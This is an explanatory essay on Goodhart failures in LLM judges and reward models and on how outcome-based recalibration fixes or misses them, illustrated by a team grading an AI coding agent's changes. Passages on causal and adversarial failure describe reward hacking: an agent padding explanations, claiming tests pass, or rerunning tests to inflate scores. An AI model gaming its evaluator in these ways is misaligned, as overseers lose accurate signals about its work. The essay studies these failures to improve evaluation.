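# Which Goodhart failures outcome-based recalibration of evaluators fixes, and which it worsens

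## Evaluators, outcomes and the four ways a measure fails

An automatic evaluator is a model or rule that scores a piece of work, usually one produced by an AI system. Two common kinds are the LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade, and the reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Organisations use the scores to decide what to accept, and developers use them to train further systems. In outcome-based recalibration, an operator later checks what became of the work and refits the evaluator so that its scores predict that outcome.

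Goodhart's law is the main reason to doubt scores that people or machines are trying to raise. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This can happen in several ways, and a correction that works on one may do nothing for another.

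### The score, the outcome and the goal

Suppose a software team lets an AI coding agent propose changes to its code. The agent is the policy, the system that produces the scored work. An LLM judge gives each proposed change a score, S, from 0 to 100. The team merges the changes that score well, and 30 days later it records whether anyone has reverted (undone) each one. That record is the outcome measure, Y. The team's goal, V, is software that works and that people can maintain. Nobody records V, so the team uses Y as a stand-in.

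The chain from S to Y to V has two gaps. S may depart from Y, as when the judge gives 90 to a change that a colleague reverts the next morning. Y may also depart from V, as when a messy change survives its 30 days because nobody has touched that part of the program. Recalibration uses pairs of S and Y to fit a calibration map, f, which turns a score into a predicted outcome, so its data bear only on the first gap. Even if a perfect map turned a score of 80 into the true chance that such a change survives 30 days, the team would still not know how much survival is worth.

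Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the same distinction in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied what happens when a reward model departs from the labels it learned to predict, and they identified the mismatch between those labels and actual human intent as a further problem that their set-up did not capture. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) instead uses a single "proxy gap" between the unobserved objective and a training reward built from human annotations, AI labels or programmatic checks. Splitting this gap in two is useful for recalibration because the operator has data on only one part.

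There is some evidence that the survival of code is an imperfect measure of its quality. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code that 2,794 merged pull requests (proposed sets of changes) had added to 215 open-source repositories, and recorded when a later commit altered or deleted each line. The paper treats such modifications as neutral, and its figures support this. Of the commits that modified code from AI agents, 35.6% fixed bugs, while 38.3% made improvements or added features. A reversion is stronger evidence of a defect than a modification is, but *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) cautions that reverts can also come from refactoring or redesign. Flawed code can also survive. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that, of the issues that agents introduced and that static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running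 it) can detect, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the repositories.

The team also has to choose Y, and how it measures Y can change the result. Researchers have used windows of three, 30 and 90 days. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, half of the modified lines had lasted about 40 days or more, so a 30-day window would have missed more than half of those modifications. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, a follow-up by the same researchers (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), varied nine such measurement choices. For Devin, an autonomous coding agent, changing the method of tracking a line and the unit of counting was enough to move the estimate from "modified later than human code" to "modified sooner". Few of those differences stayed significant once the analysis accounted for the tendency of lines in one repository to change together. For agents that a developer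 supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, the direction of the result almost never changed.

### Errors that selection alone produces

The standard division of Goodhart failures into four kinds comes from Scott Garrabrant. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives each kind a simple model, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, uses the scheme as one of its frameworks. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic setting, a regulator cannot act on the goal G directly, so it admits only those states of the world in which a metric M reaches some threshold c. The software team is such a regulator when it merges every change that scores at least 85. Their models contain one metric and one goal, but the chain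 from S to Y to V has two links, so each kind of failure can arise at either link.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest kind. Its model is

M = G + noise,

with the noise normally distributed and independent of the goal. A change gets a very high score partly because it is good and partly because the judge happened to err in its favour. Whoever selects for the score selects for both. Say the judge grades 200 changes and the team merges the top ten. Those ten will on average be worse than their scores suggest, and a second run of the same judge would probably give them lower marks. If quality and noise are both normal and vary equally, a change that scores 20 points above the average is on average only 10 points better than average. It is still better, though, and the top ten remain a sensible choice. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect the most fundamental of the four, because no inexact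 metric escapes it.

Extremal Goodhart arises when selection reaches work for which the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. It has two forms. In the first, model insufficiency, the metric was a simplification that was good enough in the range where somebody checked it:

M = G + G′,

where the error term G′ is small for ordinary states and grows outside them. Suppose the judge's scores rise with the number of tests in a change, which is reasonable while changes carry between zero and twenty tests. The team then starts to admit only the very highest scorers, and gets changes with 400 tests that slow every build and break whenever anyone edits the code. The second form is a change of regime, in which the relationship itself differs on the two sides of some boundary a:

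G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a.

Perhaps changes that score above 95 are nearly all machine-generated configuration files, for which a high mark means something else. Fitting the ordinary changes more carefully would not reveal this, because they follow the first line of the formula. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare the difference between regressional and extremal error to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. They add that extremal error may come with little or no warning, because the proxy can look sound under weak optimisation.

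### Errors that need an intervention or an opponent

Both of these kinds need only selection, which means choosing among pieces of work that already exist. The team might ask the agent for 16 versions of a change and keep the one with the highest score. An intervention changes how the work is produced, such as when the team rewrites the agent's instructions or trains the agent on the scores. Training counts as an intervention here because it changes the work the agent produces, although many training methods resemble selection at each step, since they sample work and reinforce whatever scored well.

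Causal Goodhart occurs only when someone intervenes to raise a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, so the goal stays the same. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In the team's repository, careful programmers write long explanations of their changes and also write code that lasts, and the judge's scores have come to reflect the length of the explanation. Picking existing changes with long explanations does get the team more careful work, but instructing the agent to attach a long explanation to every change raises the scores without changing the code.

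Manheim and Garrabrant separate three forms by the place in the causal diagram where the regulator intervenes:

- *Metric manipulation* sets the metric and leaves everything else alone. The long explanations come close to this, as they act on the score and on nothing that makes code last.
- *Intermediary intervention* acts on a variable that lies between the goal and the metric. Working software makes the test suite pass, and a passing suite raises the score. If the team sets its build system to rerun failing tests until they happen to pass, the score rises and no longer carries the information that it used to.
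- *Shared cause intervention* acts on something that drives both. Easy tasks lead to high scores and also to lasting code, so a team that gives its agent only easy tasks will see both improve. What remains of the link between score and quality comes from whatever else affects each of them, and the score becomes a poorer guide to further choices. The team may well be better off overall, as Manheim and Garrabrant grant for this form.

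Adversarial Goodhart brings in an agent with aims of its own. One version requires no incentive from the regulator, only that the agent knows which metric the regulator will use. The model is

M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A · X,

where R marks the regulator's goal and metric, A marks the agent's, and X is whatever lifts the regulator's metric without serving the regulator's goal. Let X be the confidence of the comments in a code change, measured so that it averages zero, and let the agent be a vendor who would like the team's software to depend on the vendor's paid library. The vendor puts forward changes in which use of the library and confident comments coincide. Over all possible changes the vendor's metric has no correlation with the vendor's goal. Among the changes that clear the team's threshold, X is mostly positive, and there the two go together. The team's own selection has done the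 vendor's work.

In the other version, the regulator creates the incentive by adding its metric to the agent's existing goal. The agent then has a reason to do anything that raises the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cobra effects, after a perhaps legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. A team creates the same kind of incentive when it trains its coding agent on the judge's scores. If a comment saying that all tests pass is enough to raise the score, training will favour such comments whether or not the tests pass.

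Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four kinds of failure appear in a rough order as optimisation grows stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They warn that dealing successfully with some of them does not mean having dealt with all of them.

### Where the boundaries are in dispute

Goodhart probably did not have regressional error in mind. He wrote of a regularity that collapses, and in the purely regressional case nothing collapses, because the score was a decent but imperfect guide before anyone selected on it and is as good a guide at the top of the range as elsewhere. Gao and colleagues point out that if this simple kind of noise were the only problem, the true reward would keep rising with the proxy. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth uses a narrower definition that excludes such cases. For Neth, proxy failure is roughly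 what happens when maximising the proxy eventually makes true value go down. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match the original discussion. If recalibration turned out to repair only regressional error, then under the narrow definition it would repair no Goodhart failure at all. The broad definition, which includes regressional error, is more useful to someone running an evaluator, who loses money with either kind of failure when the merged changes disappoint.

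The opposite complaint about the adversarial category is that it is too broad. It is defined by the presence of an agent, whereas the other three are defined by statistics or causal structure, and by Manheim and Garrabrant's own account the agent causes harm through those three. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, has no separate adversarial category. It sorts failures by which part of a causal model is wrong, and calls the adversarial kind "just a special case" of an environment that has changed since the model was learned. This seems logically right, but the category is still useful in practice because an agent, unlike noise, can respond to a correction.

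The dispute that matters most for recalibration is over causal Goodhart failure. Gao and colleagues treat it as a generalisation of regressional failure. In their example, long answers tend to be good because informative answers are long. The reward model learns length as a feature, so selecting on the reward yields longer answers that are no better. They would expect this to look much like regressional error in their experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify part of that example differently. On their account, a regulator who overlooks a shared cause but only selects gets a worse case of regressional or extremal error, and causal failure begins only when the regulator intervenes. If Gao and colleagues are right that the two failures behave alike, a correction that handles noise might also handle much of the causal error, but if the intervention is what matters, a correction fitted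 beforehand may be wrong afterwards.

The thesis to be tested is that outcome-based recalibration mainly reduces regressional error and does little against causal and adversarial gaming. It can also introduce drift when the evaluator influences the outcomes its operators next use to refit it.

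## How an evaluator is recalibrated on outcomes

Recalibration is worth doing because scores are cheap and outcomes are not. The software team's judge grades a change in seconds, but the team must wait 30 days to learn whether the change survived, and an engineer may have to trace it through later edits. So the team collects outcomes for a small part of the work, learns from that part how scores relate to outcomes, and uses the scores to estimate the rest. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe such a procedure in detail and test it. For the team it would go like this:

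1. The judge scores 1,000 changes by one agent. All of them are merged changes, because a change that nobody merges has no 30-day record.
2. The team draws 100 of them at random and finds out what became of each. These are the outcome labels.
3. From the 100 pairs of score and outcome, the team fits the calibration map f.
4. It applies f to all 1,000 scores and averages the predictions.
5. It corrects that average by the residuals, the amounts by which the labelled outcomes differed from the predictions.
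6. When a new agent arrives, the team labels a sample of the new agent's changes and checks that f is still right on average.

The correction in step 5 has a simple form:

estimate = mean of f(S) over all changes + mean of (Y − f₋(S)) over the labelled changes,

where f₋ is a version of the map fitted without the change in question. Landesberg and Narayan get f₋ by splitting the data into five parts and refitting the map five times, each time leaving one part out. The precaution is necessary because the maps they use reproduce the average outcome of their own fitting data exactly, so residuals taken from that same data would always average zero. Suppose the mean prediction is 0.82 and the labelled changes did 0.03 worse than the held-out maps predicted. The team's estimate of the survival rate is then 0.79.

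Because the team drew the labelled changes at random, this estimate is sound even if f is a poor map. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives the same property from the statistics of missing data. The investigator sets each item's chance of getting a label, so the estimate of the average stays valid whatever prediction model is used. A bad f only makes the estimate less precise. The guarantee covers only the average over the pool from which the team drew its labels. It would not hold if the team labelled just the changes that someone had complained about.

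### Fitting the map by hand

Landesberg and Narayan fit f by isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing map (one that never gives a higher score a lower prediction) with the smallest total squared error. The method assumes nothing else about the shape of the relationship. This suits LLM judges, because nobody knows in advance whether a step from 60 to 70 means as much as a step from 80 to 90.

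An example with eight invented changes shows how it works. In the second row, 1 means the change survived and 0 means someone reverted it.

| Score S | 52 | 58 | 63 | 70 | 76 | 81 | 88 | 94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted f(S) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The procedure starts with each outcome as its own prediction and works from left to right. The changes at 52 and 58 get 0 and 1, which are in order. The change at 63 has outcome 0, which is lower than the 1 before it, so the procedure pools these two changes and gives both their average, 1/2. The next outcome, at 70, is also 0. This is below 1/2, so that change joins the pool, which now has one survivor out of three and a value of 1/3.

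The outcomes at 76 and 81 are both 1, so they are already in order. The outcome at 88 is 0, which is lower than the 1 at 81, so the fit pools the two and gives each 1/2. But 1/2 is lower than the 1 at 76, so the fit adds 76 to the pool. Two of these three changes survived, so each gets 2/3. The change at 94 keeps its 1. The values are now in order, so the fit is finished.

The fitted values and the outcomes both add up to 4, so the map preserves the average. A new change that scores 60 gets 1/3, because it falls inside the first pool. One that scores 99 gets 1, because the map stays flat beyond its last data point. That prediction of certain survival is based on a single labelled change. With 100 labels, the pools are larger and the ends of the map are more reliable, but they are still its least reliable part, and the team picks its changes from the top end.

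*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of three LLM judges, which graded diagnoses more strictly than a panel of medical experts did. The researchers fitted isotonic maps on 300 of the panel's scores for the models' diagnoses and 30 of its scores for diagnoses made on the ward. Afterwards the jury's average matched the panel's, but as the researchers note, the fitting guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the maps would work on new cases. The maps also narrowed the range of scores, because they raised every score while the maximum stayed at 5.

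### Remapping, adding features and retraining

The worked example remaps the evaluator's scores without changing the evaluator itself. This is the shallowest of three levels of update. A non-decreasing map cannot reverse the order of two changes, so a team that merges the ten highest-scoring changes will merge the same ten after recalibration, except where the map has created ties.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 ways of mapping LLM judges' scores onto human ratings, across five datasets. Fourteen of them brought the scores significantly closer to the ratings. The median rank correlation between judge and human was 0.494 both before and after calibration. Even the methods that could have reordered items did not improve the ranking.

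Remapping does help a team set a threshold, because a team that wants at least 80% of its merged changes to survive can read the cut-off from f but not from the raw scores. Remapping can also reverse a comparison between two agents. If one agent's two changes score 70 and 88 and another's score 76 and 78, the first agent has the higher average score, 79 against 77. Under the map in the table, though, the first agent's changes have an average predicted survival of 1/2, and the second's have 2/3.

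In the two-stage version of the procedure, f depends on the score and on another feature of the work, such as its length. The operator first fits a smooth curve that predicts the outcome from score and length together, which gives each piece of work an index. The operator then ranks the work by that index and runs isotonic regression on the ranks, which restores the correct average. Suppose the judge is too generous to changes with long explanations. Among changes that score 85, the two-stage map can predict 75% survival for those with 600 words of explanation and 88% for those with 60 words. Because changes with the same score can now get different predictions, recalibration can alter the ranking and the top ten.

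*SAJA*, a 2026 method for aligning judges with a small number of human labels, has the judge grade each text on several dimensions of a rubric and uses all of these grades in the map. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, its correlation with the human ratings was 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a one-dimensional calibration. But the map can only use features that someone has recorded. If the judge scores confident comments too high and the operator has added only length as a feature, the error remains.

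The deepest update retrains the evaluator. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), from the developers of the OpenHands coding agent, studies a situation close to the team's. In real use, signs that an agent's work succeeded are noisy, late and often missing, so the researchers trained a critic model to predict both human feedback, where available, and 24 features of the agent's behaviour that can be derived from the session record. The critic then chose among eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. On tasks where the choice could matter, its picks did 15.9 points better than random picks.

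Remapping alone cannot produce a gain in selection like this. Retraining takes more resources, though, and Subasic and colleagues note that an operator has to repeat it whenever the rubric, the domain or the underlying model changes. Retraining also invalidates any calibration map fitted to the old judge.

### The Causal Judge Evaluation experiment

Landesberg and Narayan tested remapping and the two-stage version on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous language models. They drew 5,000 prompts and kept 4,961 after technical filtering. Five policies answered every prompt:

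- a base policy, Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt;
- a clone of it with a different random seed;
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B;
- the base model with an unusual prompt that told it to imagine parallel universes and choose the answer that most improved the user's life;
- a deliberately unhelpful policy, with instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model that graded each answer from 0 to 100. The outcome was the grade that GPT-5, a stronger model about 16 times as expensive, gave the same answer under the same instructions. No user acted on the answers, and nobody tracked later results. The experiment therefore shows how well a map can predict an expensive model's grades from a cheap model's grades. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, the map will reproduce the error and the residuals will not show it. Landesberg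 and Narayan state their assumption that the outcome measure matches what people value. They say that in production it would normally come from human raters or business results.

The experiment covered 13 estimation methods, with labels for 5% to 100% of the prompts, sample sizes from 500 to about 5,000, and 50 random seeds per combination. The most relevant methods here are the raw judge average, the isotonic map, and the two-stage map with length.

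| | Raw scores | Isotonic map | Two-stage map with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in a policy's average (0–1 scale) | 0.083 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| Pairs of policies in the right order | 90.9% | 91.8% | 94.4% |

The isotonic map cut the error by 72%. Adding length improved the ranking but slightly increased the error. The gain in ranking was small. Five policies make ten pairs, so going from 90.9% to 94.4% means ranking one more pair correctly in roughly every third run. The raw scores already ranked the policies fairly well, and their main problem was their level.

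Confidence intervals improved the most. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95 times in 100. Intervals computed from raw scores contained it in none of the 50 runs, because the judge's scale was off and more data only narrowed the interval around the wrong number. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, also found that intervals contained the true value 0% of the time when a judge is biased. Calibration alone did not fix this. When Landesberg and Narayan treated the fitted map as exact, their intervals contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time, because they ignored the uncertainty in a map fitted on a few dozen labels. With 1,000 prompts and labels for 5% of them, that uncertainty made up about 90% of the total variance. The intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time once Landesberg and Narayan applied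 the residual correction and refitted the map on up to 2,000 random resamples of the data.

The error and coverage figures exclude the unhelpful policy because it was included to make the map fail. The 72% is therefore the gain for policies on which the map still held, and it does not measure how much calibration helps when a policy produces a different kind of work.

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to save the cost of generating new answers by reweighting the base policy's old answers to resemble those of another policy. Even after they stabilised the weights, the reweighting ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than chance, because the base policy rarely writes the answers that are typical of the others. The team therefore needs fresh work from a new agent to assess it, and cannot use the old agent's records instead. This is affordable if few of the answers are labelled.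 At the full sample size with 5% labelled, the procedure ordered 99% of pairs correctly for about $4, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 grade everything.

The continuous map can be biased when the calibration data has a different mix of outcomes from the test data. The older way to correct an imperfect judge is to turn its scores into pass or fail, measure how often it passes bad work and fails good work, and adjust the overall pass rate accordingly. In a separate comparison on 9,999 pairs of Arena answers, the map had a typical error of 0.004 and this misclassification correction 0.061. Landesberg and Narayan then changed the mix of the calibration data. Answer A won about 51% of the time in the test data. When A won only 30% of the calibration pairs, the map's estimates came out 0.14 too low, and when A won 70% they came out 0.14 too high, while the misclassification correction's estimates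 barely changed.

The map f estimates the chance of a good outcome given a score. Unlike the judge's error rates on good and on bad work, that chance depends on how common good outcomes were in the calibration data. If the team fits f during a month of unusually hard tasks, f will underrate the agent in an ordinary month, even though neither the judge nor the agent has changed.

### Testing the map on a new policy

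Step 6 is essential because a map fitted on one policy's work is correct on average for another policy only if the residuals average zero there, a condition that Landesberg and Narayan call mean transport. To test this, they propose that the operator collect roughly 50 to 200 outcome labels for the new policy, compute the residual Y − f for each, and run an ordinary t-test of whether the mean is zero. The operator keeps the map if the policy passes, and otherwise refits it on the new policy's labels or declines to state a level for that policy.

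In the Arena experiment, the clone, the larger model and the parallel-universes prompt all passed. The unhelpful policy clearly failed, with a mean residual of −0.31, meaning that the map's predicted grades were on average 31 points higher on the 100-point scale than the ones GPT-5 gave. The map had been fitted to the base policy's sincere answers, and the same scores corresponded to much lower grades when the answers came from a model trying to mislead.

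The audit worked here, but the case was easy. An error of 0.31 is very large, and the policy still ranked last. Nobody had trained the policy to get high scores from this judge, although Landesberg and Narayan call it adversarial. It only wrote bad answers, and the judge scored some of them too high.

Smaller errors are harder to find. Suppose about 80% of the team's changes survive and the judge predicts survival only weakly. The residuals then have a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the mean of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.04. The team would have an 80% chance of noticing an error of about 0.11, or 11 percentage points. A new agent whose changes survive five percentage points less often than the map predicts would usually pass the audit. Each audit also takes at least 30 days, and the agent is already at work during that time.

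Passing this test shows only that the errors cancel on average. The map could overrate the highest-scoring changes and underrate the lowest-scoring ones by the same amount, and the mean residual would still be zero. A team that merges only high scorers would then consistently get worse outcomes than the map predicted. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this and suggest checking the residuals separately in each tenth of the score range. This is a stronger test, but each check has only a tenth of the labels.

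Landesberg and Narayan repeated the exercise on code, with real outcomes. The policies wrote solutions to 257 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, a GPT-4o mini judge estimated the chance that each solution was correct, and unit tests checked whether it was. Two of the four new policies failed the audit. One wrote deliberately buggy code, and the map overrated it by 0.28. The other was GPT-4o mini itself, whose solutions the map overrated by 0.065. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to the model judging its own work.

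For the two policies that passed, calibration reduced the error from 0.048 to 0.039 with 49 labels, to 0.033 with 97 and to 0.019 with 244. This was a very lenient test, because the base policy passed the unit tests 87.4% of the time and these two policies 87.2% and 87.4%. Using the base policy's pass rate as the estimate for both, without the judge, would have been almost exactly right. Landesberg and Narayan also report a Youden's J of only 0.05 for the judge on code correctness, where 0 means that it passes bad work as often as good. So most of the improvement probably came from learning the average pass rate rather than from the judge's scores.

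### How many labels it takes

Putting a judge on the same scale as people takes very few labels. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) fitted simple linear maps from judges' scores to people's ratings of their own conversations. With eight randomly chosen conversations, the map that worked best with larger samples left the distance between the two score distributions at 0.70, no better than without calibration. The distance fell to 0.48 with 32 conversations and 0.42 with 128. They settled on 32 conversations chosen with some care, which worked as well as 128 chosen at random.

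Subasic and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for individual scores. Stopping after 100 or 200 labels worked better than five automatic rules for detecting when a map had stopped improving. For methods that fit all their data at once, using ten times as many labels reduced the error by only 4.3%.

Even fewer labels can be enough when they are used to rewrite the evaluator. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), the judges are programs that grade how relevant a text is to a search topic. Sixteen human labels per topic raised the programs' agreement with people by 0.096 to 0.166 on the α coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement. The choice of texts to label mattered more than the number of labels, and more than half of the gain came from the first four, one for each grade. Probably the written guidelines had left open where one grade ends and the next begins, and a few examples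 settled it.

Estimating an average precisely is more demanding. Kim gives a formula for it. Let n* be the number of labels an operator would need without a judge, and R² the share of the variation in outcomes that the judge's scores predict. However many items the judge scores, the operator still needs at least

n* × (1 − R²)

labels. With n* = 200 and R² = 0.7 the floor is 60, and 65 labels are enough if the judge scores 2,000 items. With R² = 0.1 the floor is 180, so the judge can save the operator 20 labels at most.

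Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, derives rules of thumb from simulations of the residual correction. A judge is worth using when its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and is too poor to use below 0.2. Arawjo's software for the correction reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding from raw scores was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", presumably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a judge has little random error.

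A team also needs labels to choose the map, not just to fit it. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, studied two ways to combine scores from panels of up to seven judges: a simple formula, or a table with a separate prediction for every pattern of verdicts. The table can represent any interaction between the judges, but most of its cells will contain few labels or none. Across four benchmarks and several label budgets, the simple formulas had the lower error in 16 of 20 cases. Zhu and colleagues also require some labels to be held back for choosing between the candidates, so a team with 100 labels can't use all 100 for fitting. The two-stage map needs labels for both purposes too, since each added feature gives the team more to estimate and more versions to choose from.

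These numbers are probably optimistic for the software team. Nearly all of them come from human ratings, often on a five-point scale, which researchers can collect whenever they like. A yes-or-no outcome carries less information per label, and Landesberg and Narayan suggest this is why the results of their code experiment kept improving up to 974 labels. If the team reverts one merged change in twenty, 100 labels will include about five reversions, which are the only examples of failure available for fitting the map.

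## Regressional error, or noise in the score

Suppose the software team's judge is noisy but not biased. It scores some changes too high and others too low, and its errors are unrelated to how good the changes are. Recalibration handles this failure better than any other Goodhart failure. It corrects the team's forecast of how good the chosen changes will be, but the team usually still chooses the same changes.

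### The best of 100 changes

Write the score as

S = V + noise,

and let V and the noise be independent and normal, each with an average of zero. The best prediction of V from S is then a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of V and S divided by the variance of S. Because the noise is unrelated to V, that covariance is simply the variance of V:

expected V given S = k × S, where k = var(V) / (var(V) + var(noise)).

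The factor k lies between 0 and 1, so the prediction is closer to the average than the score is, which statisticians call shrinkage. The team can estimate k without knowing either variance by regressing the outcome labels on the scores, as long as Y equals V apart from random error.

The noise need not be independent of V. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) covers the case in which V and the noise are normally distributed with covariance c. The factor k is then (var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(noise) + 2c). If var(V) is 1 and var(noise) is 0.25, k is 0.80 when c is zero and 0.71 when c is 0.25. A regression on outcomes captures this difference without anyone measuring c.

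Now let both variances be 1, so that k is 1/2, and let the team merge only the best-scoring of 100 changes. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The scores have a variance of 2, hence a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. The winner's expected value is half of that, 1.77, which is what a recalibrated judge reports.

| Changes to choose from | Winner's raw score | Winner's expected value, as recalibration reports it | Value of the truly best change |
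|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Recalibration removes the forecast error, which is the difference between 3.55 and 1.77. It does not recover the difference between 1.77 and 2.51, which is quality the team missed because the judge scored the wrong change highest. Halving every score, like any strictly increasing map, leaves the order of the changes the same.

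To get better changes, the team needs a more accurate evaluator. In this model, the winner's value as a share of what a perfect evaluator would have found equals the correlation between score and goal, which here is 0.71. If new features or retraining cut the noise variance from 1 to 0.25, the correlation rises to 0.89 and the winner's expected value to 2.24. With the noisier evaluator, the team would have to choose from nearly 1,000 changes to do as well.

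So when Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect inescapable, that holds for the lost quality but not for the misleading forecast.

### The optimizer's curse

The drop from 3.55 to 1.77 is an instance of the optimizer's curse, which Demski and Garrabrant treat as another name for regressional Goodhart. The term comes from decision analysis, which involves estimating the value of several options and recommending the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option will, on average, fall short of its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest favours estimates that happen to be too high.

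If three options are equally good and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average shortfall is about 2. The shortfall is smaller when the options differ in true value, but not by as much as Smith and Winkler first reported; their 2007 correction fixed an error in the original simulation. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the corrected average shortfall is 0.54, not 0.22, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%.

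An option can fall short of its forecast and still be as good as any alternative. The analyst with three equally good options is the most disappointed of all, but no other choice would have turned out better. A team choosing among near-identical versions of one change is in much the same position. Its forecasts will be badly off, and correcting them is most of what the team can usefully do.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The analyst combines a prior, a distribution of how good such options usually are, with each estimate and its accuracy, then ranks the options by expected value. Demski and Garrabrant object that this works only if the prior reflects the world well enough, and readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay on the paper, ask where to get such a prior. Outcome labels largely solve this problem for an evaluator, because a map fitted on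 past outcomes estimates the expected value directly and nobody has to state a prior. The estimate then depends on new work resembling the old.

### Choosing among attempts at one task

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether recalibration improves choices. Five LLM judges scored four answers to each of about 500 Chatbot Arena prompts, and Landesberg compared the judges' top-ranked answers with reference scores included in the data. Isotonic calibration raised the overall correlation between judge and reference scores by about 23%, but it barely changed the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judges captured (−0.3 percentage points).

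Better judges did capture more. The normal model implies that this share should equal the correlation between judge and reference among answers to the same prompt, and the five judges come close to it:

| Judge | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible improvement captured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.27 | 24% |
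| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.23 | 19% |

The correlation must be measured among answers to the same prompt. An error that raises the scores of all four answers equally does not affect the choice between them, and neither does the judge's ability to tell easy prompts from hard ones. In Landesberg's main experiment, with 5,000 prompts and GPT-5 as the judge, the correlation was 0.47 over all answers but 0.27 within prompts, and choosing answers by the judge's scores achieved 21% of the possible improvement.

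In that experiment, 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores lay between prompts. Together with the two correlations, these figures imply that a straight-line map fitted to all the answers at once would predict about twice the true difference between two answers to the same prompt. A team that used a map fitted across tasks to pick the best of 16 versions of a change would therefore still overestimate the winner. The team cannot compare the outcomes of all 16 versions, because only the merged one gets a 30-day record. For some tasks, however, it could merge a randomly chosen version and relate survival to how far above or below the task's average that version scored.

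Landesberg's attempts to improve the judge itself had mixed results. Adding answer length to the calibration increased the share captured by 2.6 points on average, but lowered the judges' agreement with the reference on pairs of answers by 3.7 points. According to Landesberg, length broke ties between answers, which is better than having no preference, but often broke them the wrong way. Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and in 99% of cases at least two answers shared the top score.

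Asking the judge to compare two answers side by side almost eliminated ties, and on a set of 7,000 pairs it raised the share captured from 21% to 61%. But in a full tournament among four answers, side-by-side comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately. For GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, side-by-side comparison captured 12%, while separate scoring captured 26%.

Averaging several scores reduces the noise that varies between runs. If the errors were independent from one run to the next, averaging four runs would cut the noise variance to a quarter. Landesberg averaged five runs on 500 prompts, and the judge chose correctly 51.4% of the time instead of 48.4%. The gain is small, probably because most of a judge's error is the same in every run. Scoring again only where the leading answers were close gave 87% of the benefit for 23% of the extra cost.

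### Decisions that a new map does change

In the model with both variances equal to 1, a better threshold can turn a loss into a gain with the same judge. Suppose that reviewing and maintaining a merged change takes effort worth one unit of value. A team that takes scores at face value merges every change that scores above 1, about 24 in 100. A team that recalibrates finds that a score of 2 corresponds to an expected value of 1, so it merges only the roughly eight in 100 that score above 2. The other 16 have expected values between 0.5 and 1, less than the effort they take. Per 100 changes, the first team loses about 2.0 units and the second gains about 2.5.

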